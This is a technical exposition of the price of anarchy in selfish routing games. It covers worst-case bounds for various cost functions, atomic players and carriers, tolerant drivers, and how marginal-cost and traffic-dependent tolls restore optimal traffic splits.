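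Correa and colleagues also allowed roads to have a maximum capacity. Equilibria can then differ in cost, and the worst may be arbitrarily bad. Their example is Braess's network with a capacity of 1/2 on each road with cost x, plus a direct road from s to t with a high cost M. If half the travellers take s–v–w–t, they fill both limited roads, and the other half have only the direct road left. The total cost is then (M + 1)/2. If the travellers instead divide equally between the two original routes, which is also an equilibrium, the total cost is 3/2. An equilibrium that minimises the potential within the capacities always satisfies the equilibrium inequality, so the earlier bound still holds for the best equilibrium.

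### Other kinds of cost

Since the theorem reduces any network to two roads, finding the worst case for another class of costs only requires calculating α or β.

Concave costs, which rise ever more slowly as traffic grows, are no worse than linear ones. If c is concave and nonnegative, c(λr) is at least λ·c(r) for any share λ between 0 and 1, so keeping that share of the traffic on the road saves at most λ(1 − λ) of the total cost. This is never more than 1/4, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. The square root of x gives 27/23, or about 1.17. A similar argument shows that the bound for degree p holds for any function with c(λr) ≥ λ^p·c(r), including functions with fractional exponents.

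Delays on communication links behave differently because they become infinite at a finite load. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals, the average delay on a link is 1/(u − x), where u is its capacity. If the total traffic in the network is at most R and every link has a capacity of at least u, with u greater than R, Roughgarden finds that the highest price of anarchy is

½ · (1 + √(u/(u − R))).

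This bound is 1.21 at half of capacity, 2.08 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%. Without a guarantee of spare capacity, no finite bound exists, as Friedman had already noted. Requiring every link to have room for all the network's traffic is a severe condition, but Roughgarden adds that the ratio also stays finite if the equilibrium leaves some fixed amount of capacity free on each link.

The price of anarchy also has no finite bound for costs that grow faster than any polynomial, if demand can be arbitrarily large. Suppose β were below 1 for such a cost function, and choose a share λ between β and 1. Keeping that share on the road saves a fraction λ(1 − c(λr)/c(r)) of the equilibrium cost. This fraction is at most β, so c(r) is at most a fixed multiple of c(λr) at every r. A function with this property grows no faster than some power of x, which contradicts the assumption. With the cost e^x, the worst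 ratio on two roads is 1.25 at a demand of 1, 3.26 at a demand of 10 and 18.0 at a demand of 100.

Kannan, Busch and Spirakis (2013), in *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games with Superpolynomial Latency*, prove a similar result for finitely many players who cannot split their traffic. For costs such as 2^x, they construct games in which the price of anarchy grows without limit as the number of players rises, even if each player's traffic is tiny.

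Selfish choice is optimal in any network where every road has a cost of the form ax, even if a differs between roads. The total cost Σ ax² is then twice the potential, so the flow that minimises one minimises the other. Selfish choice is also optimal if every cost is ax^p with the same p, however large. The two-road game is therefore inefficient because it combines a steep road with a flat one, not because of steepness alone.

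| Cost of a trip on each road | Highest price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| ax^p, with the same p on every road | 1 |
| Concave, including ax + b | 1.333 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 1.626 |
| Polynomial of degree 3 | 1.896 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 2.151 |
| Polynomial of degree p | 1/(1 − k), roughly p / ln p |
| Queueing delay, total traffic at most 90% of the smallest capacity | 2.08 |
| Queueing delay, no guaranteed spare capacity | unbounded |
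| Faster than any polynomial, any demand | unbounded |

### The free-flow objection

The worst case depends on a choice between a route that takes no time when empty and one that takes a fixed, positive time regardless of traffic. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, argue that real commuters never choose between such a pair, because they rule out absurdly long routes before they think about traffic. They also show that the shape of the network does affect the price of anarchy in models that exclude such pairs.

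Their parameter θ limits how much a traveller's routes may differ in free-flow time, the travel time on empty roads. The slowest route may take at most 1 + θ times as long as the fastest, so all of a traveller's routes take the same time when empty if θ = 0, and one may take twice as long as another if θ = 1. The two roads have free-flow times of 1 and 0, so θ is infinite. The parameter does not limit how much congestion can slow a route.

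For costs of the form a + bx^p, their formulas give these worst cases:

| θ | p = 4, any network | p = 4, parallel roads | p = 100, any network | p = 100, parallel roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 8.1 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 10.8 | 1.90 |
| No limit | 2.15 | 2.15 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

With θ = 0, the free-flow part of the total cost is the same for every possible flow. The rest is p + 1 times the corresponding part of the potential, so the equilibrium, which minimizes the potential, also minimizes the total cost. With no limit on θ, Roughgarden's theorem applies, and the worst case on parallel roads is as bad as the worst case on any network. For values of θ between these extremes, larger networks do worse than parallel roads, and the difference widens as p grows. On parallel roads the price of anarchy never exceeds 1 + θ for any p. In general networks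 it still grows without bound for any θ above 0, roughly as θ/(1 + θ) times p / ln p. A limit on free-flow times therefore reduces the price of anarchy much less than parallel roads alone would suggest.

Benita and colleagues prove this with networks made of many levels of roads. Roads on the first level have almost no free-flow cost, and those on the last have a constant cost. The free-flow cost rises by a factor of 1 + θ from each level to the next. Each traveller chooses only between a road on one level and a road on the next, so every choice stays within the limit. At equilibrium everyone takes the lower-level road. In the better flow everyone moves up one level, and each road carries less traffic because the later levels have more roads. The network spans the same range of free-flow costs as the two-road game, but in small steps.

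The objection does not contradict Roughgarden's theorem. His upper bound still holds, because games with a limited θ are a subset of the games it covers. The theorem also says that some network attains the bound, but this assumes that a network may combine the permitted cost functions in any way. The objection changes that assumption, and a finite θ rules out the two-road network that attains the Pigou bound. For degree 4 and θ = 1, selfish choice can add at most 70% to the optimal cost, well below the 115% that the bound allows.

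Correa and colleagues instead limit congestion itself, by assuming that each road's cost when empty is at least a share η of its cost at equilibrium. The price of anarchy is then at most 1/(1 − (1 − η)β) in any network. With polynomial costs, two roads reach this bound exactly when the congestible one costs η + (1 − η)x^p, so the shape of the network remains irrelevant. This is because η restricts each road separately, and the proof also proceeds road by road, whereas θ restricts how a traveller's routes compare with one another.

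Correa and colleagues support their assumption with figures that the Texas Transportation Institute published in 2005. Congested trips in Los Angeles, the most congested city in the United States, took 1.75 times as long as trips on uncongested roads. But this is a citywide average, and the bound requires every road to satisfy the limit.

The evidence for a small θ is also indirect. Benita and colleagues used data from sensors that students in Singapore wore in 2016. For 449 car journeys, they compared the route taken with the fastest available route, timing both as if the roads were empty. In nearly 80% of them, the chosen route took less than twice as long as the fastest, and they conclude that θ = 1 is a good estimate. But θ also depends on routes that travellers consider and reject, so, as Benita and colleagues acknowledge, the routes taken give only a lower limit for it. That limit is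 no help in the two-road game, where everyone at equilibrium takes the congestible road. This road is also the faster one when empty, so the same method would put θ at 0 when its true value is infinite.

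## What changes when players are few, large or imprecise

The price of anarchy grows as p / ln p when each traveller is too small to affect the traffic on any road and switches routes for even the slightest saving in time. A freight company with a tenth of the trucks on a route doesn't meet the first condition, and a driver who ignores a difference of half a minute doesn't meet the second.

On the two roads, changing the number and size of the players cannot push the price of anarchy above 1/(1 − k), which is about 18.3 for p = 100. Any player can limit their cost to 1 per unit of traffic by using only the constant-cost road, so the total cost at equilibrium is at most 1, and every split costs at least 1 − k. Larger networks may not have a road like that, and there a few large players can cause far more inefficiency than many small ones.

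### Players who cannot split their traffic

Suppose that each of n players controls 1/n of the traffic and must send all of it down one road. Game theorists call such a game atomic. When j players use the congestible road, a trip on it costs (j/n)^p.

It is an equilibrium for all n players to take the congestible road, because each has a cost of 1 and would have the same cost on the constant road. It is also an equilibrium for exactly one player to take the constant road. That player has a cost of 1 and would have the same cost after switching, because the congestible road would then be full. The other n − 1 players each have a cost of (1 − 1/n)^p, which is below 1, so they would lose by switching. There are no other equilibria, because with two or more players on the constant road, any of them would gain by switching.

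The equilibrium with one player on the constant road has a total cost of

1/n + (1 − 1/n)^(p+1).

With n = 20 and p = 100, the cost is 0.056 when one player takes the constant-cost road and 1 when everyone takes the congestible road. Both assignments are equilibria. The first is also optimal for 20 whole players, because one player is 5% of the traffic, close to the ideal 4.5%. The price of anarchy is 18.0 because it uses the worst equilibrium. The price of stability, the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimum, is 1.

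| Players n (p = 100) | Cost of the worst equilibrium | Cost of the best equilibrium | Cost of the best assignment | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 18.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.055 | 18.3 | 16.6 |

The best equilibrium diverts at most one player, whose share of the traffic shrinks as n grows. With a thousand players, the two equilibria have nearly the same cost, and in the limit of negligible players they coincide.

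### Whole players in larger networks

The upper bound of 18.3 still holds on any set of parallel roads if the players are equal in size and share an origin and a destination. *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (Fotakis, 2008) proves that the price of anarchy in this case is at most the Pigou bound, and extends the result to networks in which every route contains a road that no other route uses. The bound fails outside such networks, even for linear costs.

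The price of anarchy can be higher when players are few and large. In *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005) give an example with three places, u, v and w. Four players with one unit of traffic each travel from u to v, from u to w, from v to w and from w to v. The direct road for each trip costs x, the number of players on it, and the roads from v and w back to u cost nothing. If everyone travels directly, each player has a cost of 1 and the total is 4. If everyone goes through the third place instead, the costs are 3, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 10. This is also an equilibrium, because no player can lower their cost by switching to the direct road. For example, the player going from u to v would still have a cost of 3, since two players already use that road. The price of anarchy is therefore 5/2, compared with at most 4/3 for negligible players.

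The ratio of 5/2 is also the highest possible for equal players and costs of the form ax + b. The proof in Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, takes only a few lines, and it shows where Roughgarden's argument breaks down. A player who considers a road that f others use has to reckon with a cost of c(f + 1), not c(f). With f and g now counting the players on each road at equilibrium and at the optimum, the equilibrium inequality weakens to

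Σ f·c(f) ≤ Σ g·c(f + 1).

If every road has cost x, this becomes Σ f² ≤ Σ g(f + 1). For whole numbers, g(f + 1) is at most f²/3 + 5g²/3. Two thirds of the equilibrium cost is therefore at most five thirds of the optimal cost, so the price of anarchy is at most 5/2.

Adding players does not bring the ratio back towards 4/3. For every number of players from three upwards, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias construct a game with a ratio of exactly 5/2, in which at most two players share any resource at the bad equilibrium. The nonatomic theory therefore applies only when each player is small compared with the traffic on each road, which is a stronger condition than being small compared with the network's total traffic.

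For polynomial costs of degree p, Awerbuch and colleagues put the price of anarchy between orders of p^(p/2) and 2^p·p^(p+1). Their lower bound uses roads that all cost x^p, a case in which negligible players would choose optimally. The roads form levels, with fewer roads at each higher level. At equilibrium, k players share each road on level k, at a cost of k^p each. A road one level down carries k − 1 players, so a player who moved there alone would still face a cost of k^p. But there are as many roads on level k − 1 as players on level k, so if everybody moved down a level together, each would have a road to themselves at a cost of 1. For p = 4 and many levels, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost approaches 52. Steep costs are enough to cause this waste, even without a flat road, because players can only move one at a time.

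*Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (Hao and Michini, 2023) cites exact values that Aland and colleagues later found for the worst-case price of anarchy with whole players. These values lie between ⌊Φ⌋^(p+1) and Φ^(p+1), where Φ is the positive solution of (x + 1)^p = x^(p+1) and ⌊Φ⌋ is Φ rounded down. Φ grows like p / ln p, as does the worst case for negligible players, so the worst case for whole players is roughly the worst case for negligible players raised to the power p + 1. For p = 100, the worst case for whole players exceeds 10^147.

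Hao and Michini's own results concern equal players with a common origin and destination. The layout of the network, which is irrelevant for negligible players, now matters a great deal:

| Network | Negligible players, p = 4 | Equal whole players, p = 4 | Growth with p for whole players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | 2.15 | 2.15 | p / ln p |
| Series-parallel | 2.15 | at most 31 | between orders of 2^p / p and 2^p |
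| Any | 2.15 | 243 to 277 | Φ^(p+1) |

A series-parallel network is built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The upper bound for these networks is 2^(p+1) − 1, which is the increase in a road's total cost when a second player joins the first, divided by the first player's cost when alone. Exponential waste requires a chain of two-road choices that lies side by side with another route. The chain alone is not enough, because a player's choice in one pair of roads does not affect the costs in the others, so the chain is never worse than its worst pair.

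According to Hao and Michini, *Weighted Congestion Games* (Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden, 2010) and a later paper by the same researchers show that when players control different amounts of traffic, even networks of parallel roads reach the worst case for any network. This takes more than two roads, since the constant road still limits the damage in the original game. With linear costs, the worst ratio rises only from 2.5 to 2.618, which Awerbuch and colleagues obtain from the same triangle by giving 1.618 units of traffic to each of the two players who start at u. There may also be no equilibrium. Roughgarden describes a small network in which two players, with 1 and 2 units of traffic, keep changing routes in response to each other forever.

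For equal players, the best equilibrium is much less inefficient, with a cost at most p + 1 times the optimum. This is a special case of a bound in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018). The potential argument that gave p + 1 for negligible players also works here, but only for the equilibrium that minimises the potential. For unequal players, the same paper proves that even the best equilibrium's cost, relative to the optimum, can grow exponentially with the degree of the cost functions.

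### How fragile the worst equilibria are

In the triangle, the levels of roads and the two roads, each player at the bad equilibrium would do just as well on the route that the optimum assigns to them. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that this holds in any game with equal players who cannot split their traffic, if the game attains the worst ratio for its number of players and class of costs.

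Hill and colleagues also measure how far a game is from such a tie. Their stability margin is the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone to their route in the social optimum, divided by the total cost at equilibrium. A linear program gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy for each margin. In their computations for eight players with cubic costs, the bound falls steadily as the margin grows. They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, and that players can escape them by choosing at random among routes of equal cost.

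The two-road game supports this only in part. With 20 players and p = 100, lowering the cost of the constant road from 1 to 0.999 removes the equilibrium with everyone on the congestible road, and the price of anarchy drops from 18 to 1. If the constant road costs 1.001 instead, the good equilibrium disappears, everyone strictly prefers the congestible road, and the ratio is still 18. Even when the constant road costs 2, the ratio is 9.5, although the one player whom a planner would divert would see their cost double. The stability margin is then only 0.05, because 19 of the 20 players would not have to change roads. The theorem is about games that attain the worst ratio exactly, and a game without any ties can still come close to that ratio, or reach about half of it.

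Random tie-breaking helps when there are ties. Suppose that at each step one of the 20 players, picked at random, reconsiders and tosses a coin if both roads cost the same. When everyone is on the congestible road, whoever reconsiders has an even chance of leaving. After someone leaves, only that player is indifferent, and they are picked just one time in 20. The game therefore spends 20/21 of the time in the better equilibrium, and the average total cost is about 0.10. With a thousand players, random tie-breaking hardly matters, because even the better equilibrium has a total cost of 0.905.

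### Carriers that split their traffic

A freight company can usually send some trucks one way and the rest another. Let k equal carriers each control 1/k of the traffic. If a carrier sends an amount y down the congestible road, and the total there is x, its own cost is

y·x^p + (1/k − y).

Sending slightly more down that road changes this cost at a rate of x^p + y·p·x^(p−1) − 1, which has to be zero at equilibrium. The condition is the same for every carrier, so all of them choose y = x/k. This gives

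(1 + p/k)·x^p = 1, or x = (1 + p/k)^(−1/p),

and a total cost of

1 − (p/(k + p))·(1 + p/k)^(−1/p).

A single carrier achieves the optimum, and as k grows the total cost approaches 1.

| Number of carriers k | Ratio to the optimum, p = 4 | Ratio to the optimum, p = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 2.07 | 9.23 |
| 1000 | 2.14 | 16.7 |
| Negligible players | 2.15 | 18.3 |

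A large carrier delays its own trucks along with everybody else's, so it bears part of the externality. For a trip on the congestible road, a negligible driver counts a cost of x^p, a planner counts (1 + p)x^p, and a carrier with a 1/k share of the traffic counts (1 + p/k)x^p. With ten such carriers and p = 100, each carrier counts a cost of 11 at full load, while a planner counts 101. The carriers therefore move 2.4% of the traffic to the constant road. The ideal is 4.5%, but most of the benefit comes from the first traffic moved.

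With a fixed number of carriers k, the ratio also no longer grows without bound as p increases. For large p, the carriers' total cost is about (k + ln(1 + p/k))/p and the optimal cost is about (1 + ln(p + 1))/p, so the logarithms eventually dominate and the ratio tends to 1. For ten carriers, it peaks at about 2.09 near p = 50, then falls very slowly and is still 1.84 at p = 1000. The ratio grows without bound only if the number of carriers grows along with the exponent.

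How much of this extends to other networks depends on whether the carriers are alike. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, prove that with equal carriers and a single origin and destination, the equilibrium is never less efficient than with negligible players, and that it gets worse as the number of carriers rises. When carriers differ, neither statement holds in general. The paper gives examples in which the equilibrium among carriers has a higher total cost than the one among negligible travellers, and others in which companies that merge end up with higher costs than when they competed. It also reports problems with earlier papers, including a result of Roughgarden's that Awerbuch and colleagues had cited as showing that all the nonatomic bounds extend to carriers.

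### Drivers who accept a slower route

Imprecision can be modelled by letting drivers stay on any route that costs at most 1 + e times as much as the cheapest one. Some of them will then put up with the constant road as long as 1 ≤ (1 + e)x^p. The lightest load on the congestible road that meets this condition is x = (1 + e)^(−1/p), and for e up to p the largest possible saving is

(e/(1 + e))·(1 + e)^(−1/p).

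This is less than e for every exponent. With a tolerance of 10%, the total cost can fall by 8.9% for p = 4 and by 9.1% for p = 100. A steeper road cannot make the reduction much larger, because drivers leave the constant road once the other road's cost is lower by more than their tolerance. Tolerance cannot raise the total cost here, because no split of traffic between the two roads costs more than 1.

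The formula is the same as for carriers, with e in place of p/k. Ten carriers with p = 100 thus produce the same split as drivers who would accept a route 11 times as costly as the best one, which is far more than one would expect commuters to tolerate.

A small tolerance for slower routes can save much more time in longer networks. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, join h copies of the linear two-road network end to end. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the congestible road in every copy, and a trip takes time h. Suppose instead that each driver takes the constant road in just one copy, with the drivers spread evenly over the copies. For h = 10, each congestible road then carries 0.9 of the traffic, and a trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest alternative, staying on the congestible roads throughout, takes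 9. Drivers who tolerate a route about 1% slower than the fastest can therefore have trips 9% shorter than at the exact equilibrium. Saving 9% on a single pair of roads requires the diverted drivers to accept a route 11% slower than the fastest. The chain requires less tolerance because each driver takes the slower road in only one copy and benefits from reduced congestion in the other nine.

A high exponent magnifies the effect. If each driver again uses one constant road, but in a chain of 100 pairs with p = 100, each congestible road carries 99% of the traffic at a cost of 0.37. Every trip then costs 63% less than at the exact equilibrium but is only 1.7% slower than the fastest route available.

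Cheng and Jiang prove that for small e the largest relative saving in any network with polynomial costs is about √(p·e), and that the largest relative increase is about the same. This approximation holds only when e is well below 1/p. For p = 100 and a tolerance of 0.01%, the exact limit on the saving is 9.3%, compared with less than 0.01% on the two roads. In series-parallel networks whose routes have at most h roads, the saving is at most about h·e and the increase at most e, so to a first approximation these limits don't depend on the exponent, as on the two roads. The larger changes, of order √e, occur in networks of the Braess type even when no route has more than three roads.

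Earlier work, such as *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2011), compared approximate equilibria with the optimum. For linear costs, the bounds this implies allow tolerant drivers' cost to be anywhere from 3/4 to 4/3 of the exact equilibrium cost, even as the tolerance e approaches 0. Cheng and Jiang instead compare approximate equilibria with the exact equilibrium, and their bounds on the ratio approach 1.

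Drivers' tolerance for a slightly slower route does not guarantee any of these savings, because tolerant drivers are just as content when everyone takes the congestible road. Cheng and Jiang have in mind navigation apps, which could steer drivers centrally by recommending the slower route to the right number of them.

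## Taxes that make selfish drivers choose the best split

A toll can make individual drivers account for the delay they cause everyone else, as large carriers already do in part. The standard choice is the marginal-cost toll, also called a Pigouvian tax, which charges each driver for that delay, measured at the optimal flow.

### The toll on the two roads

At load x, the externality on the congestible road is p·x^p. At the optimal load x*, a trip there costs 1/(p + 1), so the toll is

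p/(p + 1).

The toll on the variable-cost road is 0.8 for p = 4 and 0.990 for p = 100, where one unit of money is worth one unit of travel cost. The constant-cost road has no externality, so it needs no toll.

With the toll in place, a driver compares x^p + p/(p + 1) on the congestible road with 1 on the constant road. The two are equal only when x^p = 1/(p + 1), which means x = x*. When x is below x*, the congestible road has the lower total, so drivers move onto it, and when x is above x*, they leave. The optimal flow is therefore the only equilibrium.

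The toll depends on the externality at the optimum, which for p = 100 is just under 1, compared with 100 on the untaxed road. If an official measured the externality before introducing the toll and charged for it in full, the toll would be p. For any p of at least 1, no driver would pay that much to avoid a road that costs 1.

### The general theorem

The same rule works on any network. Let g be the optimal flow, and suppose that every road's cost c is differentiable and never falls as traffic grows. Charge a toll of

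g·c′(g)

on each road. Then g is an equilibrium flow.

The proof uses the rule of equal marginal costs. At the optimal flow, every route in use has the lowest marginal cost available, since otherwise moving a little traffic to another route would lower the total cost. A road with optimal flow g has marginal cost c(g) + g·c′(g), which equals a driver's travel time c(g) plus the toll g·c′(g). So every driver is already on a route with the lowest sum of time and tolls.

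Roughgarden credits the theorem to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, and notes that it doesn't require x·c(x) to be convex. The tolls also can't lead to a worse equilibrium. With the tolls fixed, each road has the same cost in every equilibrium, so its traffic can differ from g only where its cost is flat, and there c′(g) and the toll are both zero. Every equilibrium therefore has the same toll revenue and the same total of travel time plus tolls, so the total travel time is also the same.

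When the number of trips is fixed, only the differences in cost between routes affect how drivers split. If two parallel roads are both congested, a toll on one of them is enough, as McDonald notes. The toll must equal the difference between the two roads' externalities.

### Who gains

At a demand of 1, every driver bears a cost of 1 before the toll. With the toll, drivers on the constant road still bear 1, and those on the congestible road bear 1/(p + 1) in time and p/(p + 1) in toll, which also adds up to 1. The toll reduces the total cost, which excludes tolls, from 1 to 1 − k, but no driver is better off.

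The authority collects the whole gain as toll revenue. The x* drivers on the congestible road each pay p/(p + 1), for a total of x*p/(p + 1) = k, the full saving. If the authority refunds this equally to all travellers, each one's net cost falls to 1 − k, which is 0.465 for p = 4 and 0.055 for p = 100. The refund must not depend on the route, since drivers who got their own toll back would ignore it. If the authority instead spends the money on something that travellers value at half its cost, they get half the gain.

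When demand is below 1, the toll leaves drivers worse off unless they get something back. With p = 4 and a demand of 0.9, each driver bears a cost of 0.656 before the toll and 1 after it. The total travel cost falls from 0.590 to 0.365, but drivers pay 0.535 in tolls. McDonald attributes much of the public resistance to road pricing to this effect, arguing that a toll can reduce congestion only if it raises the combined time and money cost of using the road. That is true on the two roads when demand is below 1, but drivers break even when demand is 1 or more.

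### When nobody gets the revenue

Tolls can't always be refunded, because refunds may be too costly to organise or the "toll" may itself be a delay, such as a wait at a barrier. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, therefore count tolls as a cost to drivers alongside travel time. They prove that with linear costs and a single origin and destination, marginal-cost tolls never lower the combined cost of tolls and travel time. They add that the same holds for costs of the form ax^p + b if p is the same on every road, which includes the two-road game.

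The proof uses the scaling rule that links optimal and equilibrium flows. At load x, a driver's cost including the toll is (p + 1)ax^p + b, which equals the cost of the same road without a toll at the heavier load x/x*. Drivers' costs under the tolls are therefore the same as on untolled roads with 1/x* times the demand. Since the cost of a trip never falls as demand grows, the tolls can't leave drivers better off. They affect drivers' costs as much as doubling traffic would when p = 1, and as much as increasing it by about half would when p = 4.

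Other tolls can help even if the money is lost. In Braess's network, a toll of 1/2 on the free road from v to w sends drivers back to the two original routes. Each driver's cost falls from 2 to 3/2, and nobody pays the toll because nobody uses that road. Marginal-cost tolls produce the same flow but charge 1/2 on each of the two roads with cost x. Every driver uses one of these roads, so each driver's time plus toll stays at 2.

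A toll so high that nobody pays it has the same effect as closing the road. Cole and colleagues prove that with linear costs, no system of tolls beats the best set of closures when tolls count as a cost. With other cost functions, tolls can do better than closures by a factor of up to about n/2 in a network with n junctions. Even with linear costs, no fast algorithm can find tolls guaranteed to come within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Charging no tolls already guarantees a factor of 4/3, because that is the highest possible price of anarchy with linear costs.

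### Drivers who value time differently

The break-even result for drivers depends on everyone's trading time for money at the same rate. Suppose instead that each driver minimises time + m·toll, where the weight m is small for someone who cares much more about time than money. Line the drivers up from the lowest m to the highest. The first x* of them should stay on the congestible road, so the toll t has to leave the driver at position x* indifferent between the roads. If that driver's weight is m*, then 1/(p + 1) + m*·t = 1, and

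t = p/((p + 1)·m*).

Suppose p = 4, half the drivers have a weight of 1/2, and the other half have a weight of 2. The optimal load is 0.669, so the indifferent driver belongs to the second group and the toll is 0.4. Drivers in the first group all pay the toll, which is equivalent to 0.2 units of time for them. Their travel time is also 0.2, so their total cost falls from 1 to 0.4. The second group's cost stays at 1 on either road. The average cost therefore falls to 0.70 even without a refund, and nobody is worse off. If the authority also shares out the revenue equally, each driver receives 0.267, which is worth 0.535 units of time to the second group but only 0.134 to the first.

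In larger networks, drivers with different weights may rank many routes differently. Earlier extensions of marginal-cost pricing dealt with this by charging different drivers different tolls on the same road, which requires knowing each driver's weight. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, prove that one toll per road is enough for any mix of drivers with a common origin and destination, as long as every driver gives tolls some weight. The proof uses a rule that raises the toll on roads with more than their optimal traffic and lowers it on roads with less. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are tolls the rule leaves unchanged, and most of the proof is spent showing that these tolls produce optimal traffic. The proof doesn't give a way to calculate the tolls, but if there are finitely many kinds of driver and costs are convex,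 the right tolls are the solutions of a manageable system of linear inequalities. A computer can then find them and even pick the set that takes the least money from drivers.

With two roads, not every driver has to care about the toll for it to work. It fails only if more than a fraction x* of drivers ignore it, for example because an employer pays. With p = 100, only 4.5% of the traffic has to move to the other road, so 95% of drivers could ignore the toll and the split would still be optimal.

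Cole and colleagues also ask when the burden of tolls stays within a fixed multiple of the optimal travel time in every network. For this, the weights must rise without limit along the line of drivers, as they do if the driver at position a has weight 1/(1 − a)². With these weights, the right toll on the two roads with p = 100 is 0.002, and time plus tolls is 0.097, compared with 1 without a toll. So if drivers' weights are unequal enough, a toll can remove most of the inefficiency even if nobody benefits from the revenue. Bounded weights give no such guarantee. In the two-group example, travel time at the optimum tends to 0 as p grows, but time plus tolls tends to 0.625.

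### Tolls that are too low or too high

An authority is unlikely to know the right toll exactly. If all drivers value time alike and the toll is t, with t between 0 and 1, traffic on the congestible road settles where x^p = 1 − t. Each driver there saves t in travel time compared with the untaxed equilibrium, so the total cost is

1 − t(1 − t)^(1/p).

| Toll t | Total cost, p = 4 | Total cost, p = 10 | Total cost, p = 100 |
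|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.580 | 0.533 | 0.503 |
| 0.8 | 0.465 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| 0.9 | 0.494 | 0.285 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 | 0.687 | 0.375 | 0.055 |
| 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.499 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A toll of t cannot reduce the total cost by more than t, so when p is large, charging half the right toll loses roughly half the benefit. A planner does much better by moving half the right number of people. With p = 100, that brings the total cost down to 0.122, while half the right toll brings it down only to 0.51. The low toll moves just 0.7% of the traffic, because the road's cost rises so steeply with load that a tiny reduction in load offsets the toll.

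Overcharging is riskier, because a toll of 1 empties the congestible road. The right toll is only 1/(p + 1) below that, so overcharging by 25% is enough to empty the road when p = 4, and by 1% when p = 100. Most of the damage occurs only when the toll is very close to 1. With p = 100, a toll one ten-billionth below 1 would still leave 79% of the traffic on the road.

This sensitivity near an empty road matches a general bound in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026). For networks in which every road's cost rises with the same power p of its traffic, the paper proves that a toll error of size d changes the equilibrium flow by at most a constant times d^(1/p). When p is large, this bound allows a tiny error to shift a lot of traffic. The paper also shows that the shift is at most proportional to the error if the roads concerned keep some minimum of traffic.

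The sudden drop in traffic at t = 1 also depends on the drivers being identical. If they value time differently, those who value it most keep paying as the toll rises, and the road empties gradually.

### A toll that follows the traffic

An authority can avoid most of these errors by letting the toll vary with traffic. If it charges p·x^p when it observes load x, drivers on the congestible road face a combined travel time and toll of (p + 1)x^p, and they settle at x*. The toll is p times the current travel time on that road or, if the road has a free-flow time, p times the congestion delay alone. The authority needs to know the exponent, but not the optimal flow or the travel time on the alternative road.

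If the authority gets the toll wrong by a factor of two, the error applies to the amount of a fixed toll or to the multiplier p of a varying toll.

| Total cost | p = 4 | p = 10 | p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right toll of either kind | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.055 |
| Fixed toll, half the right amount | 0.648 | 0.572 | 0.508 |
| Fixed toll, twice the right amount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Varying toll, half the right multiplier | 0.493 | 0.303 | 0.057 |
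| Varying toll, twice the right multiplier | 0.487 | 0.298 | 0.056 |

The varying toll keeps the total cost within 7% of the optimum in all these cases. If the toll is too high, drivers leave the road, and the toll falls before the road empties.

*Stability and optimality of multi-scale transportation networks with distributed dynamic tolls* (2018) extends the idea to whole networks, with a toll on each road that depends only on the traffic on that road. When two parameters in its model of how traffic adjusts are small, the long-run flow is close to the optimum. Fixed marginal-cost tolls, by contrast, would require the authority to know the optimal flow and the amount of traffic entering the network.

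### One toll for every level of demand

On the two roads, though, a fixed toll of p/(p + 1) produces the best split at every level of demand. If demand is at most x*, the congestible road costs at most 1/(p + 1) + p/(p + 1) = 1 with the toll, so everyone uses it, which is optimal. If demand is higher, the load on that road stays at x* and the remaining traffic takes the constant road, which is also optimal. In light traffic the toll is far above the externality, but it doesn't change anyone's route.

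The authority has to calculate the toll at a demand of at least x*. With p = 4, the marginal-cost formula gives a toll of 0.518 at a demand of 0.6. If the authority keeps that toll when demand rises to 1, the total cost is 22% above the optimum.

How far does this extend? Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, prove that tolls which are optimal at every demand exist if and only if the costs are shifted monomials, the form ax^p + b that the Bureau of Public Roads formula uses. It is easy to see why this form works when all roads share the same p. The marginal cost of a road is then (p + 1)ax^p + b. Dividing by p + 1 gives

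ax^p + b/(p + 1),

which ranks routes in the same order. This is the ordinary cost of the road minus a fixed amount, b·p/(p + 1). So if the authority pays drivers a subsidy of p/(p + 1) times each road's free-flow cost, they choose the optimal flow whatever the demand. On the two roads, this means subsidising the constant road by p/(p + 1), which has the same effect on route choice as charging that amount on the other road.

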